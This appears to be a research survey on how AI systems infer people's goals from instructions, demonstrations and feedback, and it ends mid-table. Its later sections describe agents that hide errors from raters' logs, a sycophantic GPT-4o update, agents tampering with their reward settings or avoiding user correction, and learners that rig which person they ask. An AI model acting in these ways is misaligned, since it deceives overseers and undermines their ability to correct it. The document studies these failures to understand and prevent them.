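Speakers also leave things out because the listener can see what they are doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who puts three plates on a table and asks an assistant, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but her actions show that she is laying the table for three, so the assistant should bring three of each.

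Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for both of them. She carries out her own part and sometimes summarises a few of the next steps aloud. For each goal she might have, the system works out a joint plan and asks two questions. How likely is someone with this plan to have acted as she did? And how likely is she to have said this? A language model answers the second question by estimating the probability of her exact words, given the steps she might have been summarising. The system multiplies the two probabilities at every step:

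P(goal, plan | words, actions) ∝ P(goal, plan) × Π P(words at step *t* | plan) × P(her action at step *t* | plan)

The product leaves out the assistant's own actions, although the plan covers them. If the assistant counted them as evidence, it might conclude from having stood still that her goal didn't require its help.

The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible, so it can help before it is certain which goal the person has. In one puzzle, the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. Only one leads to both gems she might want, so the assistant opens that one.

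The researchers wrote 30 puzzles about keys and gems and 25 household tasks, and measured how much probability each method gave to the person's true goal.

| Evidence used | Keys and gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 |

People who saw the same puzzles gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their judgments correlated with the system's at 0.93. Assistants that used only one source of evidence, or took the words literally, needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long to finish the keys puzzles.

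In these tests, however, a simulated person planned in much the way the system assumed, and the agreement with human raters shows only that people watching from outside draw conclusions similar to the system's. The method also checks every possible goal one by one, which works for four gems but not for everything a person might want in a house. It can't ask the person questions either, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see adding that ability as the natural next step.

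### How far an instruction reaches

A user who tells a language model "don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" has said where the rule applies. She could have asked for no emojis at all, so the qualification suggests that she doesn't mind them elsewhere. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) found that models often apply such feedback far too widely.

One study tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Each piece applied only in some contexts. For requests the feedback covered, the study scored how much better the model followed it than before. For other requests, it scored how much the model's behaviour changed in the same respect, ideally not at all.

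| Method | Where the feedback applies | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but first reason about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Train on preferred answers to relevant requests | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt in the first row included an instruction to use the feedback only where relevant, but the model still changed its behaviour elsewhere. Asking it to reason first made it more cautious everywhere, including where the user wanted a change.

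C3PO trains a model on examples of where feedback applies and where it doesn't. GPT-4 writes some requests that the feedback covers and others that only look similar. For example, if the user wants only code in reply to Python questions, the feedback covers a request for a Python queue but not a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection. The smaller model being trained answers all the requests, then revises its answers to the ones the feedback covers. Training teaches it to prefer the revised answers for those requests and to keep giving its original answers to the rest.

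GPT-4 therefore infers the scope, and the smaller model learns to stay within it. GPT-4 also wrote many of the test requests and scored most of the answers, so the results wouldn't show whether it had misjudged what a user meant. And since every piece of feedback was meant to apply only in some situations, the test can't detect when a model treats a general rule as a local one. "Don't use emojis here" is harder to interpret than the examples in the study, because "here" could mean this email, emails to this person or anything to do with work.

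Scope also includes how long an instruction applies. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from verbal feedback, points out that the same words can have very different effects depending on when a system uses them. A comment in a conversation may correct one answer and leave the model unchanged. If a developer trains on the comment, it changes the model's weights and affects every later conversation. Some systems also store comments as lessons to retrieve later, and the survey warns that bad or outdated lessons then keep causing mistakes. A user who says "no emojis" about one email has probably not considered any of this, so the system can't tell from her words how long she wants the instruction to apply.

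### Can language models supply the interpretation?

The learner in the game with coloured shapes relied on a hand-made list of words for each colour. Language models make such lists unnecessary, which has renewed interest in how much a system could learn from words instead of rewards. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyses this question for a learner that never sees its reward and gets only verbal feedback.

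One of their examples is a problem whose solution has several steps, with a fixed number of options for each. With five steps and ten options per step, their measure of difficulty is on the order of 100,000 if the learner is told only whether the whole solution is right. It falls to about 50 if the learner is told where the first mistake is, and to about 5 if it is also told the correction.

These gains depend on the learner's ability to interpret the feedback. Xu and colleagues assume that it can check whether a hypothesis about the task is consistent with what it has heard, and that on average no wrong hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one. These assumptions are reasonable for a remark like "step three is wrong", but they are harder to satisfy when the speaker only implies something. For example, "No emojis to my boss" is literally consistent with the hypothesis that the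 user hates emojis everywhere, so a learner that ruled out only what her words contradict would keep that hypothesis.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether language models can do better. They gave their keys puzzles to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, with the same rules and instructions as the human raters. It gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, little better than picking one of the four gems at random, and its judgments correlated with people's at 0.10. However, the puzzles also require reading a map and planning several moves ahead, and the researchers suspect that this is where the model failed. Newer models have long since replaced both GPT-4V and Mistral-7B, so neither result is strong evidence of what current models can do.

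Newer models would make the old scores obsolete, but the tests would still be flawed. A model can fail the keys puzzles because it misreads the map, and it can pass the emoji test by agreeing with GPT-4 about what a user meant. The flight and mushroom experiments are better suited to this purpose. The researchers gave real people known preferences and let them choose their own messages, so anyone can check a model's reading of a message against what the speaker was trying to convey. But those speakers were playing a game in which they had every reason to be helpful, so the data can't show whether a model would notice when a speaker was careless or meant only what she said.

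## What goes wrong when the system has the wrong model of the person?

A robot can mistake someone who is simply doing a task for someone who is teaching it, or make the opposite mistake. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that whenever the person and the robot share a reward, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching (a pragmatic reader) does no better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't (a literal reader).

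### Grass and pavement

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and watches a person walk somewhere to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes each route half the time, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether the grass is off limits, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal reader raises its belief that the grass is off limits to 2/3. A pragmatic reader becomes certain of it, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The literal reader therefore infers too little if the person is teaching, and the pragmatic reader is overconfident if she isn't.

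To measure these errors, suppose a shortcut over the grass is worth 2 points if the grass is fine to cross and −2 if it isn't. The robot can also keep to the pavement for 0 points, or lose 0.5 points to ask first. When the person takes the pavement, asking is worthwhile for the literal reader but not for the pragmatic reader, which keeps to the pavement.

| Person | Robot | Average score |
|---|---|---|
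| Teaching | Pragmatic | 1.00 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.75 |
| Just walking | Literal | 0.63 |
| Just walking | Pragmatic | 0.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds for every game with a shared reward. Let U be the score, H₀ a person who just does the task, H₁ a person who teaches, R₀ the literal reader, and R₁ the pragmatic reader.

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best possible response to H₁.
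- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching a literal reader works at least as well as ignoring it.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best possible response to H₀.

The person can be irrational to any degree, as long as her teaching doesn't worsen the performance of a learner that takes it literally. But the robot must respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes she is.

Which reader a designer should build depends on how people really behave, so the ranking alone isn't enough reason to choose the literal one. In the grass example, the pragmatic reader scores 0.25 more than the literal one if the person is teaching and 0.125 less if she isn't, so it does better on average whenever more than a third of people teach.

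### What real teachers did

To find out, Milli and Dragan reused an experiment in which Ho and colleagues had 60 people cross a grid of coloured tiles, either for themselves or to show someone else which colours were safe. Each of the three colours could be safe or unsafe, so there were eight possible reward functions, and the robot had to guess the right one from a person's path. Both readers used models of people with settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match the human paths.

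As the proof predicts, the pragmatic reader did worse with people who were just crossing than the literal reader did with people who were teaching. But the literal reader also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the teachers, which the proof rules out when the robot's model is right. The difference was not statistically significant, so the careful conclusion is that pragmatic reading didn't help, even with people who had been asked to teach. The pragmatic reader did do better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem must come from how real teachers differ from the model.

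Some of the teachers may not really have been teaching. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just crossing, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When they simulated teachers who followed the teaching model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic reader's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal reader's hardly changed.

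The study also tested a blend of the two models, in which a person follows the teaching model at each step with some probability and the literal model otherwise. A probability of 0.5 fitted the teachers best as a group, and the pragmatic reader was 97% accurate with teachers simulated that way. When each simulated teacher instead had the probability that best fitted one real person, accuracy fell back to 90%. Even a blend with 1% of one model and 99% of the other fitted far better than either model alone, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the moves people made.

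This accounts for a loss of about ten percentage points, which alone would still have left the pragmatic reader ahead of the literal one. Real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and the literal reader is less affected by them. Milli and Dragan find this the more compelling reason to prefer the literal reader.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the pragmatic reader a more accurate model of teachers doesn't necessarily help it infer what they want. Milli and Dragan gave it the blended model, which predicted the real paths much better, but the robot guessed the rewards no better than before. They also use a small example to show that a model can predict people better but infer their goals worse. In the example, nine people each want A or B, and each gives one of three signals.

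| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wanted A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People who wanted B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model, if the person wants A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, if the person wants B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, if the person wants A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second model, if the person wants B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly, while the second reverses them for the people who wanted B. The nine signals are four times as probable under the first model. Yet a robot that starts with equal probabilities for A and B infers the goals more accurately with the second.

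Signals 1 and 3 give the goal away under both models, so only the three people who gave signal 2 make a difference. The first model gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, so the probability it assigns to the three true goals together is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second gives A 1/3 and B 2/3, which comes to 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints the wrong exponent for the second figure, but its conclusion holds with the right one.)

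The second model does better because its mistake about people offsets a mistake in the prior, which treated the two goals as equally common when twice as many people wanted B. With the correct prior, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128. The example is therefore a weak argument against accurate models, but a good one against judging a model of the person by its predictions alone. A model can score well on prediction by predicting details of behaviour that are the same whatever the person wants, and these details don't help to infer her goal. Designers could instead fit the model to make the inferences as accurate as possible, but this is harder to compute because it requires summing over every possible goal.

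### Accuracy or control

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot leaves the person more control. We can use their building task to test whether this answers the proof. Suppose the low shape has a starting probability of 0.1 and each robot always chooses what it thinks best. The four pairings then score 2, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.1 out of a possible 2, in the order of the grass table.

The ranking still holds, so the reply accepts the proof but changes the criterion. The proof compares average scores. The literal reader gets a good average by always completing the tall shape, which is what nine people in ten want, but the tenth can't get the low shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac care about whether each person has some way to get what she wants. That criterion is reasonable when the unlikely goal is an important one, such as making the robot stop, because a high average can hide that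 nobody can redirect the robot.

In this task, the pragmatic reader ends up putting its block at the side whatever the person does, so her block determines the shape. A robot with a fixed habit of building at the side would give her the same control without any theory of teaching, and she might find the habit easier to learn. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest, based on their results, that simpler robots may be better if people can teach them more easily.

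### Goals the robot can't represent

In all these examples, the right goal was among those the robot considered. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens when it isn't. A person pushes a robot arm to keep it away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. Keeping track of its uncertainty doesn't prevent this mistake, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals the robot considers.

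Their solution is to estimate the rationality parameter β afresh from each push. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down. A push that goes mostly sideways and happens to lower the arm is an inefficient way to lower it, which suggests that she wanted something else. The estimate is

β̂ = *k* / (2 × (‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²))

where *u* is the push she gave, *u*\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and *k* is the number of directions in which a push can vary. To take a simplified case with two directions, suppose she pushes 3 units sideways and 1 down, and a straight push of 1 unit down would have lowered the arm just as far. Then β̂ is 2/(2 × (10 − 1)), or 0.11. If she had pushed only 0.3 units sideways, it would have been about 11.

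The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned something it knows about, and uses this to scale the update described earlier for pushes:

θ_new = θ_old + α × *w* × (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The weight *w* ranges from 0, where the robot learns nothing, to 1, where it learns as much as before. β therefore now measures the robot's situational confidence instead of a fixed trait of the person. Situational confidence is how well the robot's assumptions explain what she is doing at this moment.

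To calibrate the method, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a robot arm carrying a cup to correct the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. The researchers then computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. It was significantly higher for pushes meant to correct a known feature, and close to zero for the rest. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as informative would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

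In the main study, 12 participants corrected a robot that learned from each push either fully or in proportion to its confidence. The two methods did equally well in the two tasks where the robot had a feature for what participants were correcting. In the other two tasks, where it lacked that feature, the confidence-based method brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what was wanted, and participants reported less unintended learning to undo. They didn't rate the robot any higher with this method for completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

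That last result is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn the reason for it, and the person may have to push again next time. The method also can't distinguish a clumsy push meant to correct the cup's height from a skilful one meant to correct something the robot's model leaves out. In both cases, though, it is sensible to learn less.

### Options the person never had

A robot may consider the right goals and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

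If a person does something that the robot assumed was impossible, the robot can at least detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. To study errors that the robot can't detect this way, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across grids with lava. Each simulated person showed the best path available to her, but the robot assumed that she had a different set of paths to choose from. The researchers measured regret against a robot that knew the true set, so a negative figure means that the error happened to help.

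| Could she have shown the best path? | The robot's assumed choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

Most errors did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every row. The first two rows mirror each other because, if a person would choose the same path from either of two sets, mistaking the first set for the second raises regret by exactly as much as the reverse mistake lowers it. When both mistakes are equally likely, their effects cancel out.

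The last row includes a case with a regret of nearly 25. Inference goes most wrong when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. For instance, someone whose only available paths are long and run through lava will choose the one with slightly less lava. If the robot thinks she turned down several shorter paths with less lava, it concludes that she likes both lava and long walks, when she dislikes both.

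Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, because the robot is then less likely to leave out options that were even worse than the one the person chose. This advice is reasonable on average, but assuming too large a set causes the peanut error. It also causes the error in the paper's test of a realistic bias, in which the simulated person considers only paths that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests the end of a task. The robot wrongly assumes that she rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and its regret is 0.67. Designers can improve on the general rule if they find out what people notice and consider. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and most of their choice sets were random.

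### Many people read as one

Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard formula assumes annotators share one set of preferences, although they differ in values, expertise and attention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies a related assumption, that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers a true signal.

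*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she was following. The paper's example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families.

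Suppose, for example, that 80% of users lose 1 point when the assistant mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average. But if all users pick the answer they prefer, the answer with the grant loses 80% of the comparisons. The fitted reward for mentioning it is then ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and a model trained on that reward will leave the grant out.

A better algorithm couldn't recover the average from these comparisons. If the low-income students gained only 1 point, mentioning the grant would be worth −0.6 on average, yet every annotator would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit is general and that, with many possible answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this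 rule can fail to rank first an answer that would beat every other one head to head. Annotators can also sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

A few people with extreme preferences can dominate average benefit, so it isn't always the better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree if the hidden context affects every answer in the same random way. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because the students' income matters a lot for one answer and very little for others.

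Oddly, less reliable annotators would help here. Suppose they follow the standard formula with β at 0.1. The well-off users, who hardly care, then choose almost at random, while the low-income students still choose the grant 73% of the time. The answer that mentions the grant now wins about 53% of comparisons, because random mistakes reveal how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a general bound. If each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, the best answer can be better on average than the Borda winner by a factor of at most

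((β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

This is 1.17 when β is 1 and about 25 when β is 10. A developer who recruits more consistent annotators may therefore lose information about which preferences are strong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the model's training data did not show which criterion applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A version that scored each answer by the bottom of its range preferred it 13.4% of the time, and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers (66.2% against 68.2%).

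Scoring answers by the bottom of their range worked well there because the harmful answers were the disputed ones. But a reward model can detect disagreement without being able to determine which side to favor. The answer about the Pell Grant is also disputed, so the same method would lower its score even further.

More recent work tries to keep different people's preferences separate. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of her own comparisons. This suits an assistant that can give each student a different answer. For a developer who has to choose one behaviour for everyone, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

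## Which signals do not express what the principal wants?

A robot can have an accurate model of its owner and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the word it heard wasn't hers or had nothing to do with what she wants. Suppose again that she either minds the robot touching her carpet (goal B) or cares only about speed (goal A). Hearing "stop" multiplies the odds on B by

P("stop" | B) / P("stop" | A)

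With the earlier numbers, the ratio is 0.73/0.12, or about 6. If it were 1, the robot would learn nothing. So four conditions must hold for the robot to learn her wishes from what she says: the ratio must differ from 1, her wishes must affect what she says, her words must reach the robot unaltered, and she must be right about what the robot is doing, since she reacts to what she thinks it is doing.

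| Condition | How it could fail on the carpet |
|---|---|
| The signal comes from the principal | A visiting child shouts "stop" |
| Her wishes influenced it | She says "stop" to every machine she sees |
| She saw what mattered | She thinks the wheels are muddy, but they are clean |
| The system did not produce or bend it | The robot plays a recording of her saying "carry on" |

A child's shout is as likely under one goal as under the other, and so is a habitual "stop", so the likelihood ratio for each is 1. The same is true of the recording, because the robot would hear it whatever she wanted. If she says "stop" because she wrongly thinks the wheels are muddy, that is still good evidence that she minds mud. But a robot that assumes she saw the wheels correctly will conclude that she minds clean wheels too.

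A condition can also partly fail. Suppose the voice is equally likely to be the owner's or a child's, and the child shouts "stop" half the time. For each goal, the robot averages the probabilities that the owner and the child would say "stop", so its belief in B rises from 0.5 to 0.67 instead of to 0.86.

### Commands and information

A language model that handles documents reads the words of many people who aren't its principals. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from her landlord that says "Please confirm by Friday". That sentence is evidence of what the landlord wants and belongs in the summary, but it isn't evidence that the user wants the assistant to reply. If she had told the assistant to do whatever the email required, replying would be right, but the assistant would be following her instruction, with the email supplying only the details.

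AI developers write rules about whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its description of how its models should behave, tells them to follow a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to resolve conflicts. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 version ranked OpenAI's own rules first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, guidelines (defaults that others can override), and untrusted text. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. It gives the model heuristics for weighing helpfulness to these principals against other values.

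A ranking alone would be a poor guide to handling instructions in documents, because a low-ranking instruction still applies when no higher-ranking one conflicts with it. Nobody told the assistant not to confirm by Friday, so if the landlord's sentence had any authority, the assistant should write to him to confirm. The 2024 version of OpenAI's rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, avoided this problem by requiring the model, by default, to treat any instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information.

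A person's authority also doesn't determine how well a signal expresses what they want. If a cooking app's developer limits the assistant to recipes and a user asks about her taxes, her question is still excellent evidence of what she wants. The developer's greater authority only affects whether the assistant should act on it.

A model still has to learn to follow these rules. It receives instructions and documents as one sequence of text, with markers showing where each part came from. A sentence in a file can be worded exactly like a request from the user, so the model has to give the markers more weight than the wording.

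### The price of a signal

Even a signal from the right person may not depend on what she wants. Suppose an office robot has an "urgent" button, and being served first is worth 5 points to someone with a deadline and 1 point to someone without. If there is no penalty for pressing it, everybody does and the robot learns nothing. If each press loses the person 2 points, perhaps because it delays their next request, only people with deadlines press it. A button with no penalty would also work if colleagues cared about each other's deadlines as much as their own, because nobody without a deadline would then want to jump the queue.

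Economists and biologists have found the same pattern in general models. Signals that senders lose nothing by sending tend to become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverge. Attaching a loss to the signal can restore the information if it deters only those who would mislead. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, note that researchers often consider some such loss essential to honesty when interests diverge. They use computations to examine how far common interest can keep signals informative without it.

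A system built to serve one person shares her interests, so any signal that takes her no effort to give should be informative. But feedback always takes some effort, since she has to notice a problem and describe it. Wilson (2014) points out that when providing information takes effort, people provide none unless they have an incentive to make that effort.

Chatbot users seem to have little incentive to give feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". Many of the other conversations may not have needed any. To find out what else holds people back, the researchers interviewed 16 users, 11 of whom had experience with complex tasks. Some found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Others repeated the request, started again, switched to another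 chatbot or did the work themselves because it was quicker. Several of the inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues analysed these interviews using Grice's maxims and found that each side's failures encouraged the other's. When a chatbot lost track of the goal, or apologised and then repeated its mistake, users stopped explaining. In a second study, 20 people used both ChatGPT and a version with features to make feedback easier. They gave better feedback, and gave it more often, when they had those features. This suggests that feedback is sparse and poor partly because giving it takes effort.

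When feedback is this sparse, a developer can learn very little from silence, because users who got what they needed and users who gave up usually both leave without commenting. Suppose a fifth of conversations go badly, and users comment on 10% of those and 2% of the rest. Users would then comment on 3.6% of all conversations, close to the real figure. A comment would raise the probability that a conversation went badly from 20% to 56%, while silence would lower it only to 18.7%.

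### What the rater can see

People who do give feedback are judging what they believe happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied how this affects RLHF, which normally assumes that raters see everything. In their model, the rater sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file, and estimates the reward by averaging over what might have happened:

G_obs(*o*) = Σ B(*s* | *o*) × G(*s*)

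Here G(*s*) is the total reward for a sequence of events *s*, and B(*s* | *o*) is the probability the rater assigns to that sequence given the log. B replaces Jeon and colleagues' grounding function, so a rating represents what the rater thinks happened. If a developer applies the standard formula, the system learns to maximise G_obs instead of G.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation, or that it tried, failed, and hid the error. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 4, skipping 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −4, because nobody knows to fix it.

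| What the agent does | True average value | As rated, if an empty log suggests a hidden failure with probability 0.1 | As rated, if that probability is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The trusting rater teaches the agent to hide its errors. With these numbers, the agent gets a better rating for showing errors only when the rater's suspicion exceeds 0.5. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version and found that the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

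A rater's suspicion can also cause problems. In another example, a successful installation leaves an empty log. If the rater assumes the agent did nothing, she teaches it to produce long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They call hiding errors deceptive inflation, where the agent earns a better rating by making the rater overestimate it more. They call the long logs overjustification, where the agent gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that when the same events always produce the same observation, a policy that is best under G_obs but not truly best must do at least one of these compared with a truly best policy. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive.

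A developer who knows what raters see and believe can partly correct for it. In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The ratings therefore can't show whether the rater would value the two successes differently, and a reward function that greatly favours hiding errors may fit the data perfectly. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's limited view into the learning method, the method found the best policy in three of four simulated cases, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine the answer.

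These experiments used simulated raters and gave the method their exact beliefs. As evidence from real training, the paper cites two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the work or had limited time. Lang and colleagues suggest fully inspecting some of the work or letting raters question the system about what they can't see, though getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem.

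### Approval and flattery

A chatbot user can read a whole answer without knowing whether it is true or what will happen if she follows it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that gave users' approval a larger role in training. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

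The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so its account supports the conclusion that user approval contributed to the flattery, but not that it was the only cause.

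OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial relied on ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it shared a weakness with the training signal. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

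OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up is evidence that the user liked an answer when she read it. A developer who treats it as evidence that the answer was good for her assumes that she could already tell when she rated it. Flattery makes this assumption less safe because it may also affect her judgment. She might approve of bad advice from a chatbot that has just praised her, but reject the same advice without the praise.

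### Feedback that the system can change

A system that can influence its feedback may have a reason to do so, depending on what it is trying to maximise. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two objectives:

Maximise the signal: E[ Σ *r*(*sₜ*; θₜ) ]

Treat the signal as evidence: E[ Σ *r*(*sₜ*; θ\*) ]

Here *sₜ* is the state of the world at step *t*, and θₜ is the reward function in use at that step, including any changes the system has made to it. The system can therefore score higher by improving the world or by altering θₜ. By contrast, θ\* is what the principal wants, which the system doesn't know and is assumed to be unable to change. Feedback is useful to the system only because it helps the system choose better actions.

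Suppose the robot presses its own approval button. A system that maximises presses has succeeded. One that treats presses as evidence knows that this press was certain whatever the owner wanted, so its beliefs don't change and it has wasted its effort. More generally, if the system uses Bayes' rule and takes its own action *a* into account, then for every action

Σ P(*s* | *a*) × P(*r* | *s*, *a*) = P(*r*)

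where the sum runs over the signals *s* that might follow. The system can expect to become better informed, but it can't expect any action to move its beliefs towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent visits her, but the agent can also reach the function's settings and change them itself.

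| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Changes the settings to reward both, and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its current reward function, planning for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
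| What the user wants, with her correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores future changes also has no reason to tamper, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions. But only the agent that treats a correction as evidence has a reason to seek one.

This result depends on the feedback having no other use. If a five-star rating also attracts customers, a system serving a shopkeeper has a reason to collect stars whether or not they are informative. The principal must also not care about the feedback itself, and the feedback must not reveal anything useful about how the world works.

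Even when these assumptions hold, the system still has an incentive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The system also needs a likelihood that allows for tampering, because the usual formula describes a person choosing the better option, and altered feedback need not follow that pattern. A robot that plays the recording of its owner saying "carry on", but models every "carry on" as her free choice, would treat the recording as her permission.

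### Choosing whom to ask

A system that learns from people's answers can also sometimes choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child earns 10 points for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. The researchers call such a learning process riggable because the learner's actions change what it can expect to learn.

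The researchers tested this in a small grid where every move carries a penalty of 0.1. The father is one square from the start, and the mother is two squares away on the opposite side. Without an answer, the agent weights the two careers equally. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Score it gives itself | True score | Score of an agent that follows the mother's answer |
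|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then becomes a banker | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
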